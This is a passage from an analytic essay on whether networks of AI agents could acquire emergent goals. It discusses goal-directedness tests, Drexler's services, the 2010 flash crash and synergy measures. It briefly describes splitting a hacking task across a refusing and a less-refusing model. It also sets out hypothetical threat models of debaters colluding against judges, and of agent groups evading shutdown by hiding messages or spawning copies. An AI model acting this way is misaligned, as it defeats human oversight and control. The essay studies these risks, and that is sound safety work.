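Abel and colleagues go further and argue that agency always depends on the observer's choices, such as where to draw the agent's boundary. When a person feels their way with a stick, the stick could be part of the agent or part of its surroundings. Kenton and colleagues accept that whether their method finds an agent can depend on which variables the model includes. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the method can find an agent in one version of a causal model but not in another that is essentially the same, where the versions differ only in whether they have separate variables for the rules. The same objection applies to Jørgensen and colleagues' test, which also uses separate variables for the rules.

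Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a measurement of it shows only how well a particular model fits a particular system.

Dennett would largely agree about what the measurement shows, but he doesn't think this makes agency subjective. A car's speed depends on a frame of reference, and it isn't subjective either. We are free to take the intentional stance towards anything, but whether it predicts well is a matter of fact. Similarly, medical researchers were free to add up two kinds of cholesterol, but that did not make the total a good guide to heart disease. Dennett also accepts that two different interpretations of a person could be about equally good, in which case that too is a fact about the person.

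This is a good reply if the aim is to predict what a group will do, but it leaves the question "Is this group an agent?" incomplete until someone specifies the description and the goal. It also won't satisfy those who think only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own, because predicting a group's behaviour doesn't show whose goal it is pursuing. Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim their definition covers everything philosophers mean by agency.

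### Testing groups of language-model agents

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their test to groups of language-model agents, but leave this to future work. Suppose several agents run a website. One writes articles, one chooses the layout, and one decides when to publish. None is told to attract visitors, but the group seems to be maximising the number of visitors. If this is the group's goal, we can predict how it would respond to changes. If short articles began to attract more visitors than long ones, and the agents could find this out, the group should switch to short articles. If a change in the law meant that visitors came only at night, it should publish at night.

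Experimenters would have to make many changes like these, since a group might respond to one of them by chance. They would also need to compare the group hypothesis with alternatives, such as the hypothesis that each agent is just doing its own job. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes an earlier method that calculates the probability that a system is better described as an "agent" than as a "device", though its inventors tried it only in small grid worlds. For the website, the most useful changes would be those for which the group and individual hypotheses predict different results.

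A group might also fail to reach a goal because it is not capable enough. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define a model's goal-directedness by the extent to which it uses its capabilities to pursue a goal, and found that most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers took similar precautions with a single agent, testing its capabilities before altering its surroundings. Its behaviour held up when the changes left the task equally difficult, but harder tasks and irrelevant objects that looked like goals affected it. A group easily distracted by such objects would be a weaker candidate for having the goal in question.

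Interaction between agents makes this harder. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice racing for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which depends on what the first mouse expects the second to think. The calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Experimenters could avoid many of them by running the real agents in a simulation and comparing the results with the simple model, instead of calculating what the agents ought to do. Rajcic and Søgaard also recommend simulation, but to observe how goal-directed behaviour arises, not to measure goals. Another difficulty is that the mathematics describes behaviour that has settled, whereas the behaviour of agents that keep learning from one another may cycle indefinitely.

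Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results like Proposition 16 could also reassure us that a collective agent has not formed. Their example is a safety method in which two AI models debate and a judge decides between them. It works only if the debaters really oppose each other rather than collude. Proposition 16 probably can't offer much reassurance here. Even if we treat the debaters' rules as fixed because their weights are frozen, the debaters respond to almost everything they read, and any summary of the debate short enough to be useful would leave out most of what they read.

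## The argument that networks of AI could acquire goals nobody gave them

The fear that two debating AI models might collude is part of a broader worry that many limited AI systems could together form one agent with its own goals. Drexler discussed this possibility in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), when many people assumed that a system of highly capable AI agents should be treated as a single agent. He called the case for that assumption "extraordinarily weak" but did not dismiss the worry altogether.

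### From AI services to emergent agency

Drexler pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services instead of one artificial mind. One service might translate, another might design machines, and others would develop new services. Together they could do everything a single general-purpose AI could, but each would have a limited task. A translation system is finished once it has translated the sentence, so acquiring money or power would serve no purpose, however intelligent the system is.

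He gave several reasons why such services wouldn't merge into one agent. There is no standard way to combine the goals of several agents into one goal. Some services would work against each other by design, for example when one proposes plans and another looks for faults in them. And a customer can consult one service without its competitor, which would be impossible if the two were a single agent.

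Drexler also thought that collusion among AI systems would be fragile. It is easiest among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is much harder among many different systems that each handle one problem at a time and remember nothing afterwards.

Drexler still expected the services as a whole to show tendencies, which he called tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light. People keep using software that works well, so the system tends to preserve itself. Services that people value earn money, so the system also tends to gain resources. He thought that the world economy already has these tendencies, and that it would be misleading to say it has a will. But he noted that evolution had produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors, and he wanted researchers to study when connected services might start to behave like an agent.

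Drexler's reassurance depended on people building AI in a particular way, and developers have since moved away from it. Many AI agents now have memories and carry out long tasks. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues point out in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that the agents in a group may be copies of one model and can exchange information very quickly. They count this as an advantage over human organisations, because copies are less likely to be at odds with each other. But Drexler thought that similarity and constant contact would make collusion easier.

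Tomašev and colleagues suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents. In their example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third analyses the trends. A coordinating agent then writes a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. They think a patchwork could eventually form without a coordinator, and that people might not notice at first. However, their argument is mainly about the group's capabilities and doesn't establish what goals it would have.

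### Emergent capabilities and emergent goals

Hammond and colleagues treat emergent capabilities and emergent goals as separate risks. An emergent capability is something a group can do that none of its members can do alone. Suppose one AI system plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules, and a third works out how to make them. If connected, they could repeatedly test and improve designs for a dangerous chemical. The group could be dangerous without a goal of its own, because a person could supply one.

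Researchers have demonstrated a similar case by combining a highly capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model that refused fewer of them. An attacker could split a hacking task between them, giving the difficult but innocent-looking parts to the capable model and the openly harmful parts to the weaker one. The models did not need a shared goal, or even any information about each other.

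An emergent goal doesn't require any new ability, because a group could pursue something it is bad at achieving. Hammond and colleagues, who take Dennett's view of what having a goal means, suggest that groups of advanced agents might come to seek power, compete with other groups, or preserve themselves. They argue that self-preservation could arise because agents may come to rely on one another. If each needs the others to finish its work, the group might act to keep itself running, even though no agent would have done so on its own.

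The argument's closest thing to a real example is a swarm of simple robots, modelled on termites, that builds large structures without central control. The robots' designers wanted these structures, so building them was not an emergent goal.

### The moderation bots

Hammond and colleagues' clearest example of an emergent goal is hypothetical. A social network uses many moderation bots, some set to increase engagement and others to filter out content that users dislike. None of the bots has instructions about politics, but together they could gradually and systematically shift users' political views.

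An example with made-up numbers shows how this might happen. Suppose 60% of users support party A and write 120 posts, while the other 40% support party B and write 80. Users report posts from the other side, so the filtering bot removes 30% of B's posts and 20% of A's. That leaves 96 posts for A and 56 for B. The engagement bot then shows each post in proportion to the share of users who support its party. Party A gets 96 × 0.6 = 57.6 units of attention and B gets 56 × 0.4 = 22.4, so A receives 72% of the attention with 60% of the users. If seeing more of A's posts wins it more supporters, its advantage will grow in the next round.

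The bots amplify whichever side is ahead. If B had started with 60% of the users, the same bots would have given B 72% of the views. If a scandal turned most users against A halfway through, the bots would start to favour B, whereas a group whose goal was A's victory would work harder for A. Someone who assumed the bots wanted A to win could still predict what happens while A stayed ahead.

Even the combined effect is less surprising than it looks, because each bot already favours the majority by itself. With these numbers, filtering alone would give A 63% of the views and ranking alone would give it 69%. The bots would be an example of an emergent goal only if they kept steering users towards the same political outcome after circumstances changed. Hammond and colleagues say only that the bots may act as a "(seemingly) goal-directed collective". The harm to users could be just as great whether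 or not the bots have a goal.

### From safe parts to catastrophe

These ideas suggest a path to catastrophe:

1. Every AI agent passes its own safety tests.
2. When the agents interact, or when people keep some and discard others, this favours an outcome for the group that nobody chose.
3. The group corrects for disturbances, so it continues to bring about that outcome when people try to prevent it.
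4. No person or organisation owns the whole group or is able to switch it off.

Of these steps, the claim that safe agents can form an unsafe group has the strongest support. When Hammond and colleagues wrote, developers tested their systems in isolation, and the hacking example shows what such tests can miss. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, cite the computer scientist John Rushby, who describes two ways safe components can produce unsafe behaviour. They may interact in a way nobody anticipated, or one may send something unexpected through a known connection. *Institutional AI* (2026) also concludes that a collective of safe agents is not safe by default.

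Good arguments support the second step too. Drexler's tropisms are outcomes that nobody chose, and they arise because people keep the services that work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* identifies open environments as a particular concern, because agents remain there for a long time, change their surroundings, and develop shared norms. But a tropism isn't necessarily harmful, since Drexler's list also includes the improvement of technology.

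The claim that the group would correct for disturbances is mostly an assumption. Hammond and colleagues describe one way it could happen, through mutual reliance, but give no example. *Institutional AI* proposes that beyond a certain threshold, interventions aimed at individual agents no longer restore a group's balance. This may well be true, but it doesn't imply that the group is resisting them. Replacing one driver won't clear a traffic jam, because the jam comes from the number of cars and how drivers respond to one another. A group of AI agents could likewise persist after any one member is repaired, without doing anything to protect itself.

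Whether anyone could switch off a group of AI agents depends on who runs them and where. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents built on openly available software may be hard to control, that they may operate in many countries, and that it is often unclear who is liable for what they do. Tomašev and colleagues add that central oversight may be impossible when so many parties are involved. These are good reasons to worry about agents scattered across the internet, but they apply much less to agents that all run on one company's servers, since the company can turn those off if it notices the problem in time.

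A catastrophe would also require the group to be capable enough to cause one. The patchwork argument is relevant here because a group could be much more capable than any agent tested for safety. But it doesn't support the claim that the group would resist correction. That claim is the weakest step, and the one that distinguishes a collective agent from an ordinary accident in a complicated system.

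### Hossaini's simpler and less intelligent danger

A different version of the argument doesn't assume that the group is highly capable. Hossaini (2025) argues in *Modelling the Threat from AI* that we should worry less about superintelligence and more about machines that acquire the kind of agency bacteria have, since bacteria kill more people than smart bombs do despite being unintelligent.

Hossaini uses "agency" to mean roughly self-maintenance and reproduction, both powered by energy that an organism captures from its surroundings. Evolution produced organisms like this long before it produced intelligence. He mentions a crude robot from the 1990s whose small neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. He thinks that if such a machine could make its own replacements, it could cause widespread harm without being intelligent, as smallpox and zebra mussels have done.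 He calls such machines "biodigital agents".

In this version of the argument, goals would emerge through natural selection. If programs copied themselves with small variations, those better at obtaining resources and avoiding deletion would become more common. After enough generations, the survivors would act as if they wanted to survive, although nobody had given them that goal. This explains how a system might come to correct for disturbances, which is largely an assumption in the other versions. It would also partly satisfy those who think that only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own.

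But Hossaini gives no example of a machine or program that has evolved in this way. He writes that, as far as we know, computer viruses don't mutate spontaneously. AI agents that can write software might supply the missing variation by altering their own code, but selection would have an effect only if enough of them ran for long enough.

He suggests that biodigital agents might already exist on the internet, and proposes searching for them by auditing the energy that digital systems use. This would be a useful check, because a spreading program has to use somebody's computers and electricity. He also wants engineering standards to limit machines' ability to take energy directly from their surroundings. These would do little about a program that ran on stolen or rented servers, because the servers' owners would supply the energy. Like a biological virus, it could do enormous harm while depending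 on its hosts.

One program that copied itself well would be enough to create this danger, even if no group became an agent. Each copy could be a separate agent competing with the others, as bacteria often do.

### Great harm with no collective agent

On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated trading programs made the fall much faster. Explaining what they did doesn't require attributing a goal to them as a group.

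According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, regulators traced the start of the crash to a trader who wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index. The trader used a program that tried each minute to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, whatever the price.

This rule works well when heavy trading means many willing buyers. On that day, heavy trading often meant that high-speed trading programs were passing the same contracts among themselves. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the selling program would offer 1,800 in the next. If the other programs then pushed the total up to 100,000 by buying and quickly reselling, it would offer 9,000, even though there were no new buyers. The added selling led to more trading, which made the program sell still more.

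FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that between 2.32 and 2.45 pm, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts, while those who wanted to increase theirs bought only about 50,000. At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic exchange safeguard stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, there was less pressure to sell and more interest in buying, and prices soon began to recover.

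The programs' behaviour after the pause is good evidence that they had no shared goal of lowering prices. The original program went on selling until 2.51, but prices rose anyway. None of the other programs tried to restart the fall, or moved their trades somewhere the pause did not apply to keep prices falling. The five-second pause broke the loop because nothing in the market was trying to maintain it.

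Hammond and colleagues also use the flash crash as an example, but of a feedback loop rather than emergent agency. They note that later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. They expect faster AI agents to make such events more common because people will have less time to react.

Feedback loops are only one way for agents to do harm without forming a larger agent. Several companies' agents might each take as much of a shared resource as they can until none is left. Agents that rely on the same model might all make the same mistake at once. Hammond and colleagues stress that even capable agents that do what their users want and have very similar objectives can produce disastrous results together. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports experiments in which groups of AI agents reproduced familiar failures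 of human societies without being told to, and safeguards on the individual agents were not enough to prevent this.

Some experts who worry about losing control of AI have this kind of harm in mind. One of the 272 participants in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expected people to lose track of millions of AI agents whose interactions produce patterns that nobody foresaw or intended. Another thought that multi-agent systems mostly make other risks worse and pose little risk themselves. The two disagree about how serious the problem is, but neither comment depends on a group having a goal.

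The best case against focusing on emergent goals is that ordinary causes are enough to make networks of AI catastrophic, that many of these causes have already done harm in markets and other human institutions, and that a collective agent is an extra assumption with much weaker evidence. This is a strong reason to look at ordinary causes first, but a less convincing reason to think that a collective agent could never form, since termites and human cells also interact through feedback loops.

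### What kind of emergence this would take

Darius and colleagues, who work at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin, use a classification by the computer scientist Jochen Fromm. It depends mainly on whether the behaviour of the whole affects the parts in return:

| Type | How the whole affects its parts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | It has no effect on them | A mechanical watch; waves on water |
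| II, stable | Its effects keep the system in balance | Web text stays reliable because people correct AI models' errors before new models train on it |
| II, unstable | Its effects build on themselves | A nuclear chain reaction; AI models that train on one another's uncorrected errors |
| III | Many such effects operate at once, and the system may adapt | Echo chambers on social media; the spread of mammals after the dinosaurs died out |
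| IV | Entirely new systems arise at several levels | Life; culture |

The flash crash fits the unstable form of type II. Darius and colleagues find risks from AI agents in types II and III, and think that a complicated enough system of adaptable agents could develop behaviour that people can't foresee or control. They leave out type IV because they know of no group of AI agents that shows it. In December 2025, they also wrote that no software agents set their own goals without some overall goal from their developers.

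The lack of type IV examples so far among groups of AI agents is weaker evidence against collective agents than it may seem. Type IV, which Fromm calls strong emergence, covers changes on the scale of the origin of life, so the lack of examples is unsurprising. Darius and colleagues considered type IV beyond the scope of their study and did not look for it. Type IV differs from strong emergence in Chalmers's sense, because life belongs in type IV whether or not someone with complete knowledge of chemistry could have predicted it.

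An emergent goal would not have to be that new. Even a thermostat and the room it heats are an example of the stable form of type II, since each affects the other. A group of AI agents could similarly hold some outcome steady, and if nobody had chosen that outcome, the group would have at least a simple emergent goal. If the agents also found new ways to reach it when people blocked the old ones, that would resemble the adaptive form of type III. Darius and colleagues think that some behaviour of existing AI groups, such as the conventions that language models develop in experiments, might count as adaptive, but they doubt that any of it is truly unforeseeable.

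### Why it matters whether there is an agent

A feedback loop stops when someone breaks the connection that sustains it, as happened during the five-second pause in 2010, but a collective agent would look for another way to reach its goal. If people closed the message board that its members used, the members might leave messages in file names instead. If people shut down some members, the rest might start new copies.

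Feedback loops and collective agents would therefore require different safeguards. Hammond and colleagues suggest countering feedback loops with automatic pauses, limits on how many agents interact, and rules to stop developers from updating many agents at the same time. These safeguards can be simple because a loop doesn't adapt to them, but they may still be too weak. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event. A bigger shock calls for a longer pause, but a collective agent might wait out a pause of any length or learn to avoid triggering it. Stopping it would require controlling something all its members need, such as their computers, and perhaps acting before they could prepare.

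People responding to an incident may not know whether the network is pursuing a goal. They could test this by blocking the outcome in several unrelated ways and seeing whether it returns by a new route each time. The trading programs of 2010 would have failed this test. Investigators could also apply it to the records of the OpenAI agents' message board from July 2026.

Modern AI agents complicate the test because each can look for another route to its own goal. Suppose the social network required its moderation bots to give both parties equal views. Bots that only followed fixed rules would stop favouring the majority, but bots that could learn might discover that promoting jokes the majority enjoys still raises engagement. The political drift would then resume despite the fix, although neither the individual bots nor the group had a political goal. To tell this apart from a collective agent,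 investigators would have to find a situation in which the political outcome and engagement conflict, and see which one the bots give up.

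## Whether the whole carries information that its parts lack

Levin and Watson expect much more from the exchange of information between parts than Soto and Sonnenschein do. Information theory could help under either view, because it offers a way to measure whether an exchange has produced anything that the parts did not already have. Its test of emergence is fairly modest, since it requires only that the whole carry information about what happens next that no part carries alone. A result can pass this test even if someone who knew every detail could have deduced it.

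### What two parts know together

Suppose a general has to send one of two equally likely orders, "attack" or "wait". The general tosses a coin and sends the result with one courier. A second courier carries the true order if the coin landed heads and the opposite order if it landed tails. An enemy who captures only one courier learns nothing about the order, because the first carries only the result of the coin toss and the second carries a note that is false half the time. An enemy who captures both knows the order.

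Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, which is the amount needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. For a source X and an outcome Y, it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

where p stands for probability and the sum runs over every combination of values. If X and Y are unrelated, p(x,y) equals p(x)p(y) and every term is zero. Each courier's note therefore provides 0 bits about the order, while the two notes together provide 1 bit.

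Two couriers who both carried the plain order would also provide 1 bit together, so the total doesn't distinguish the two cases. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, therefore split the total into four amounts:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

Red is redundancy, the information that each source provides by itself. Un₁ and Un₂ are unique information, which only one of the sources provides. Syn is synergy, which is available only from both sources together. What one source provides alone is its unique information plus the redundancy:

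I(X₁;Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂;Y) = Red + Un₂

This method is known as partial information decomposition. Here are three cases, in bits:

| Case | Redundancy | Unique to first | Unique to second | Synergy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss and a disguised order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two copies of the order | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two people looking for keys | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.58 |

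The disguised order is an example of exclusive-or, the "exactly one of two" rule that Watson's small network computes. The example of the keys is adapted from Williams and Beer. The keys are equally likely to be in the car, at the office or at home. One person searches the car and the other searches the office. Either search narrows down the possibilities, but only the two together can show that the keys are at home.

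The three equations contain four unknowns, so solving them requires a rule for measuring redundancy. Williams and Beer take each possible outcome, find the source that provides the least information about it, and average those minimums. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that this does not fully capture what redundancy means. Suppose, for example, that one courier carries an order for the cavalry and the other carries an unrelated order for the infantry. Each provides 1 bit about the pair of orders, and all of it should count as unique. But the rule compares only the amount of information each courier provides, not its content, so it counts 1 bit as redundant. To bring the total to 2 bits, it then has to count 1 bit as synergy.

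Researchers have proposed many other rules. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out that some of the requirements behind them are incompatible, so no rule is best for every purpose. The choice matters because the equations imply that

Syn = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y) + Red

Any rule that overstates redundancy therefore overstates synergy by the same amount.

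### A score for larger groups

With more than two parts, there are many more kinds of information to separate, such as what one part provides alone and two others provide only together. According to Riedl and Rosas, the full calculation becomes infeasible at about six parts. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, offer a practical score that avoids it. One chooses a feature V of the whole, such as the centre of a flock of birds, and calculates

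Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(part k now; V later)

If Ψ is positive, the feature predicts its own future better than the parts do when one adds up what each of them provides.

Suppose ten lights flicker at random, except that an even number of lit lights is always followed by an even number, and an odd number by an odd number. Knowing whether one light is on tells you nothing about what any light will do next, but knowing whether the total is even tells you for certain whether the next total will be even, so the score is 1 bit. Rosas and colleagues call a feature like this "a sort of statistical ghost".

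They also tested the score on the Game of Life by aiming pairs of moving patterns at each other on a board of 225 squares. The types of pattern present at the start predicted which types would be there 1,000 steps later, and the score was 0.58. The score therefore detects something that people already considered emergent, but it measures prediction, not whether anyone could explain the result from the rules.

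A serious weakness of the score is that redundancy can hide synergy. Suppose each of ten agents holds two bits, one shared by all ten and one private and random. The feature V has two parts, the shared bit and whether the private bits add up to an even number, and both parts stay the same over time. V provides 2 bits about its own future, one of which is synergy. But each agent alone provides 1 bit, because it knows the shared bit. The score subtracts that bit ten times, giving 2 − 10 = −8. A negative score is therefore inconclusive, as Rosas and colleagues acknowledge.

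*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by adding back the information that the score subtracts too many times. In the example, adding the shared bit back nine times gives the correct score of 1. The paper applies the correction to simulated flocks of ten and to schools of ten real fish. The score rose from −1.39 to 0.66 for a tightly circling flock and from about zero to 0.98 for the fish.

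However, the correction depends on the rule for redundancy. If ten unconnected agents each keep repeating their own random bit and V is the whole list of bits, the uncorrected score is correctly 0. The rule that Sas and colleagues use takes the smallest amount of information that any part provides, which is 1 bit here, and treats it as redundant. The correction then raises the emergence score to 9 bits, even though the agents are unconnected. It would be safer to compare the corrected score for the fish with the score for fish that swam at different times.

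### Ten language models guess a number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied these measures to groups of ten AI agents playing a guessing game. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know how many others are playing.

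The game is hard for agents that all behave alike. If the target is 64 and all ten agents guess 7, their total of 70 is too high, but if they all drop to 6, their total of 60 is too low. Ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so the group can succeed only if some agents change their guesses while others don't.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also had a persona with a name, occupation, personality and values. In the third, the agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do. The personas had some effect on how the agents reasoned. For example, one agent justified starting near the middle by citing its experience of "corraling cattle or wrangling numbers".

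The first of the three main tests was the practical score, with the group's error as the feature of the whole. The second measured the synergy between pairs of agents in predicting their own next guesses. The third measured how well three agents together predicted the group's next error, and whether they predicted it better than the best pair among them.

Riedl compared the results with shuffled data, in which either the agents' identities or the timing of their guesses no longer matched. This comparison is essential for the test of pairs, because that test uses Williams and Beer's rule in a situation like that of the cavalry and the infantry. If two agents ignored each other and each kept repeating a high or a low guess, the test would find 1 bit of synergy between them. Shifting one agent's guesses in time would not remove this false synergy, so only synergy above the level in the shuffled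 data counts as evidence. Riedl also repeated the analysis with a rule that tends to overstate redundancy, and described this as the more conservative choice. But by the equation for synergy above, overstating redundancy also overstates synergy, which makes the choice less conservative.

Groups in all three conditions showed slightly more synergy than the shuffled data. On the practical score, only about 3.5% of groups individually passed the usual threshold for significance, fewer than the 5% or so expected by chance. The evidence became strong only when Riedl pooled the groups. The pooled result therefore supports a weak tendency across many groups, but it would be hard to identify a particular group that was more than a collection of agents.

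The instructions clearly changed how the agents coordinated. Agents with personas differed more consistently in how high they guessed or how they adjusted, and those also told to think about the others differed most. Three agents together predicted the group's next error only when they had both personas and this instruction. But they did no better than the best two, so the instruction mainly added alignment.

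The groups succeeded about equally often in all three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014), and Riedl estimates that each increased the benefit of the other by 27%. This makes sense because the agents in the game need both alignment, to agree that the total should fall, and complementary roles, so that they don't all lower their guesses at once.

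This is a correlation, though. Riedl could randomize the instructions but not the synergy, and a group doing well for some other reason might have shown more of both. The evidence that the third condition raised success by increasing synergy narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). Three other capable models gave broadly similar results, while a small one mostly kept swinging between too high and too low. Agents running on Qwen3, a reasoning model, sometimes got stuck thinking endlessly about what the feedback meant.

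Even strong synergy in this game would not have meant that a goal had emerged, because every agent had instructions to hit the target. The experiment shows that agents' contributions to a shared task can depend on one another even when the agents never communicate.

### A synergistic core inside one model

The same kind of analysis can treat the components of a single model as the parts. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, mostly studied attention heads, which determine what a language model takes from earlier words as it writes the next one. A model has many layers with several heads in each. While models answered prompts on grammar, arithmetic, common sense and other subjects, the researchers recorded how strongly each head responded at every step, then measured the persistent synergy and redundancy between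 each pair of heads.

Heads in the middle layers had mostly synergistic relations, while those near the input and output had mostly redundant ones. The pattern appeared in several families of models, including one where the parts were larger components called experts. In one model, it was absent at the start of training and formed gradually, so the arrangement of the layers alone doesn't explain it. The human brain has a similar pattern, with more redundancy in areas for sensing and movement and more synergy in areas involved in complex thought.

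Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then switched off heads in the models, and the output changed more when they started with the most synergistic heads than when they chose heads in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered scores on difficult mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to redundant heads lowered them least. The researchers also used rewards to train a small mathematics model while letting only half its heads change, and it improved most when those were the synergistic half. When the model instead learned by copying worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

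These experiments show that the heads matter for mathematics, but not that synergy is the reason. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, which may matter for some other reason, so a better comparison would be with less synergistic heads from the same layers. The researchers also did not test whether easy tasks suffer less from the damage, although their explanation predicts it. Riedl and Rosas suggest a kind of question that would suit such a test, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there to be washed, so answering correctly requires combining the distance with the purpose of the trip.

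The measure is crude. It reduces a head's activity at each step to a single number, its strength, and omits the model's other main component, the layers that may store much of its factual knowledge. It also measures only the information the heads' activity carries about their own later activity, not about anything the model might be trying to achieve. The core is therefore evidence that training makes the parts of a model work together, but it isn't evidence for or against the model having goals.

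### Voices within one reasoning model

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this text often reads like an argument between several people. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) used another language model to look for distinct voices in the reasoning on 8,262 problems. The reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B included self-questioning and changes of perspective far more often than that of similar models without reasoning training, even when the texts were equally long. In one chemistry problem, the second model identified five voices, including a sceptical one that kept checking assumptions.

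To test whether this conversational style helps, Kim and colleagues found a pattern of activity in a smaller model that accompanies exclamations like "Oh!" in dialogue. When they amplified it, the model's accuracy on puzzles such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. In another experiment, they rewarded a model only for correct answers in the required format, and it began to question and contradict itself more. Models first trained on dialogues also improved faster than those first trained on monologues.

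The gains are large, but they may come from checking and not from having several voices. The amplified pattern made the model verify its steps more often, which a single careful voice can also do. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) recommends testing whether a reasoning behaviour correlates with correct answers before rewarding it. The judge could tell real speakers apart fairly well in transcripts of human debates, but this doesn't establish that a model's reasoning contains separate speakers. One network writes every line with access to all the earlier ones, so the voices are much less independent than cells or separate AI agents.

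Kim and colleagues did not measure synergy, but Riedl and Rosas make a prediction that would connect the two lines of research. They suggest that writing out thoughts breaks a problem that requires a lot of synergy into easier steps. For example, someone checking whether an even number of ten lights are on can go through them one by one, combining only the running answer and the next light at each step. If Riedl and Rosas are right, reasoning models should need less synergy per word they write than other models.

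### Whether the larger scale has more causal power

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes the bolder claim that a system can have more causal power at a larger scale than at the scale of its parts, which he calls causal emergence. His original theory uses effective information, which *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) defines as the mutual information between an experimenter's interventions and their effects. The experimenter puts the system into each of its states equally often and observes what happens next.

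A machine might have four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it moves to A, B or C at random, and once in D, it stays there. If an experimenter starts it in each state equally often, the starting state provides 0.81 bits of information about the next one. If A, B and C are grouped as "on" and D is called "off", each of these two states always leads to itself. When the experimenter starts the machine in on and off equally often, the starting state provides 1 bit. The two-state description provides more information because it leaves out the random movement among A, B and C. Hoel compares this to a code that protects a message from noise.

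The main objection is that the comparison uses a different experiment at each scale. The experimenter chooses D half the time at the larger scale but only a quarter of the time at the smaller scale. If the experimenter also chooses D half the time at the smaller scale, and A, B and C a sixth of the time each, the starting state provides exactly 1 bit there too. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) says that only a larger-scale model uses the full causal capacity of some systems. That may be a good reason to prefer the larger-scale model, but the smaller-scale model already has that capacity.

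Other critics suspected that the result was a quirk of effective information. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), Comolatti and Hoel reply that causal emergence can occur under more than a dozen widely used measures of causation. In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), Hoel revises the theory so that it no longer relies on effective information, which he now thinks underestimates causal emergence.

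Causal emergence can't occur in a system where each state has exactly one possible successor and one possible predecessor. Hoel concedes this for any such system taken as a whole. The theory can still apply to computers, although they are deterministic, because their circuits constantly turn several different inputs into the same output. So a network of AI agents could well show causal emergence, but that wouldn't be enough to establish agency, since the four-state machine also shows it and has no goals.

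### Integrated information and the borders of an agent

Integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness, measures a quantity called Φ. This is roughly how much the parts of a system constrain one another's past and future states in ways that would be lost by cutting the system in two. *A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis, Massari and colleagues, 2020) uses the theory to define an agent's borders and scale. The agent is the set of parts, at whatever scale, with the highest Φ.

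Albantakis and colleagues use the example of a simulated creature that moves left and right under falling blocks. It has to catch blocks that are 3 or 6 units wide and avoid those that are 4 or 5 wide, and it gets 97.7% of them right. At the larger scale, its brain has two sensors, three inner elements and two motors. At the smaller scale, the same brain consists of 72 simple logic gates, which take four steps for every step at the larger scale. The researchers calculate that Φ is higher at the larger scale. They also argue that a single gate can cause only part of a movement, so the cause of the whole movement exists only at the larger scale.

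This determines which parts belong to the agent, a question that the other measures leave to the investigator. But Φ depends on how something is built, not only on what it does. Albantakis and colleagues designed the creature to behave exactly like one whose seven elements have no smaller parts. One can also replace a network that contains loops with a larger one that has none and responds identically over a test of any chosen length. According to the theory, Φ would fall to zero. Knowing Φ would not help someone predict what the creature would do next.

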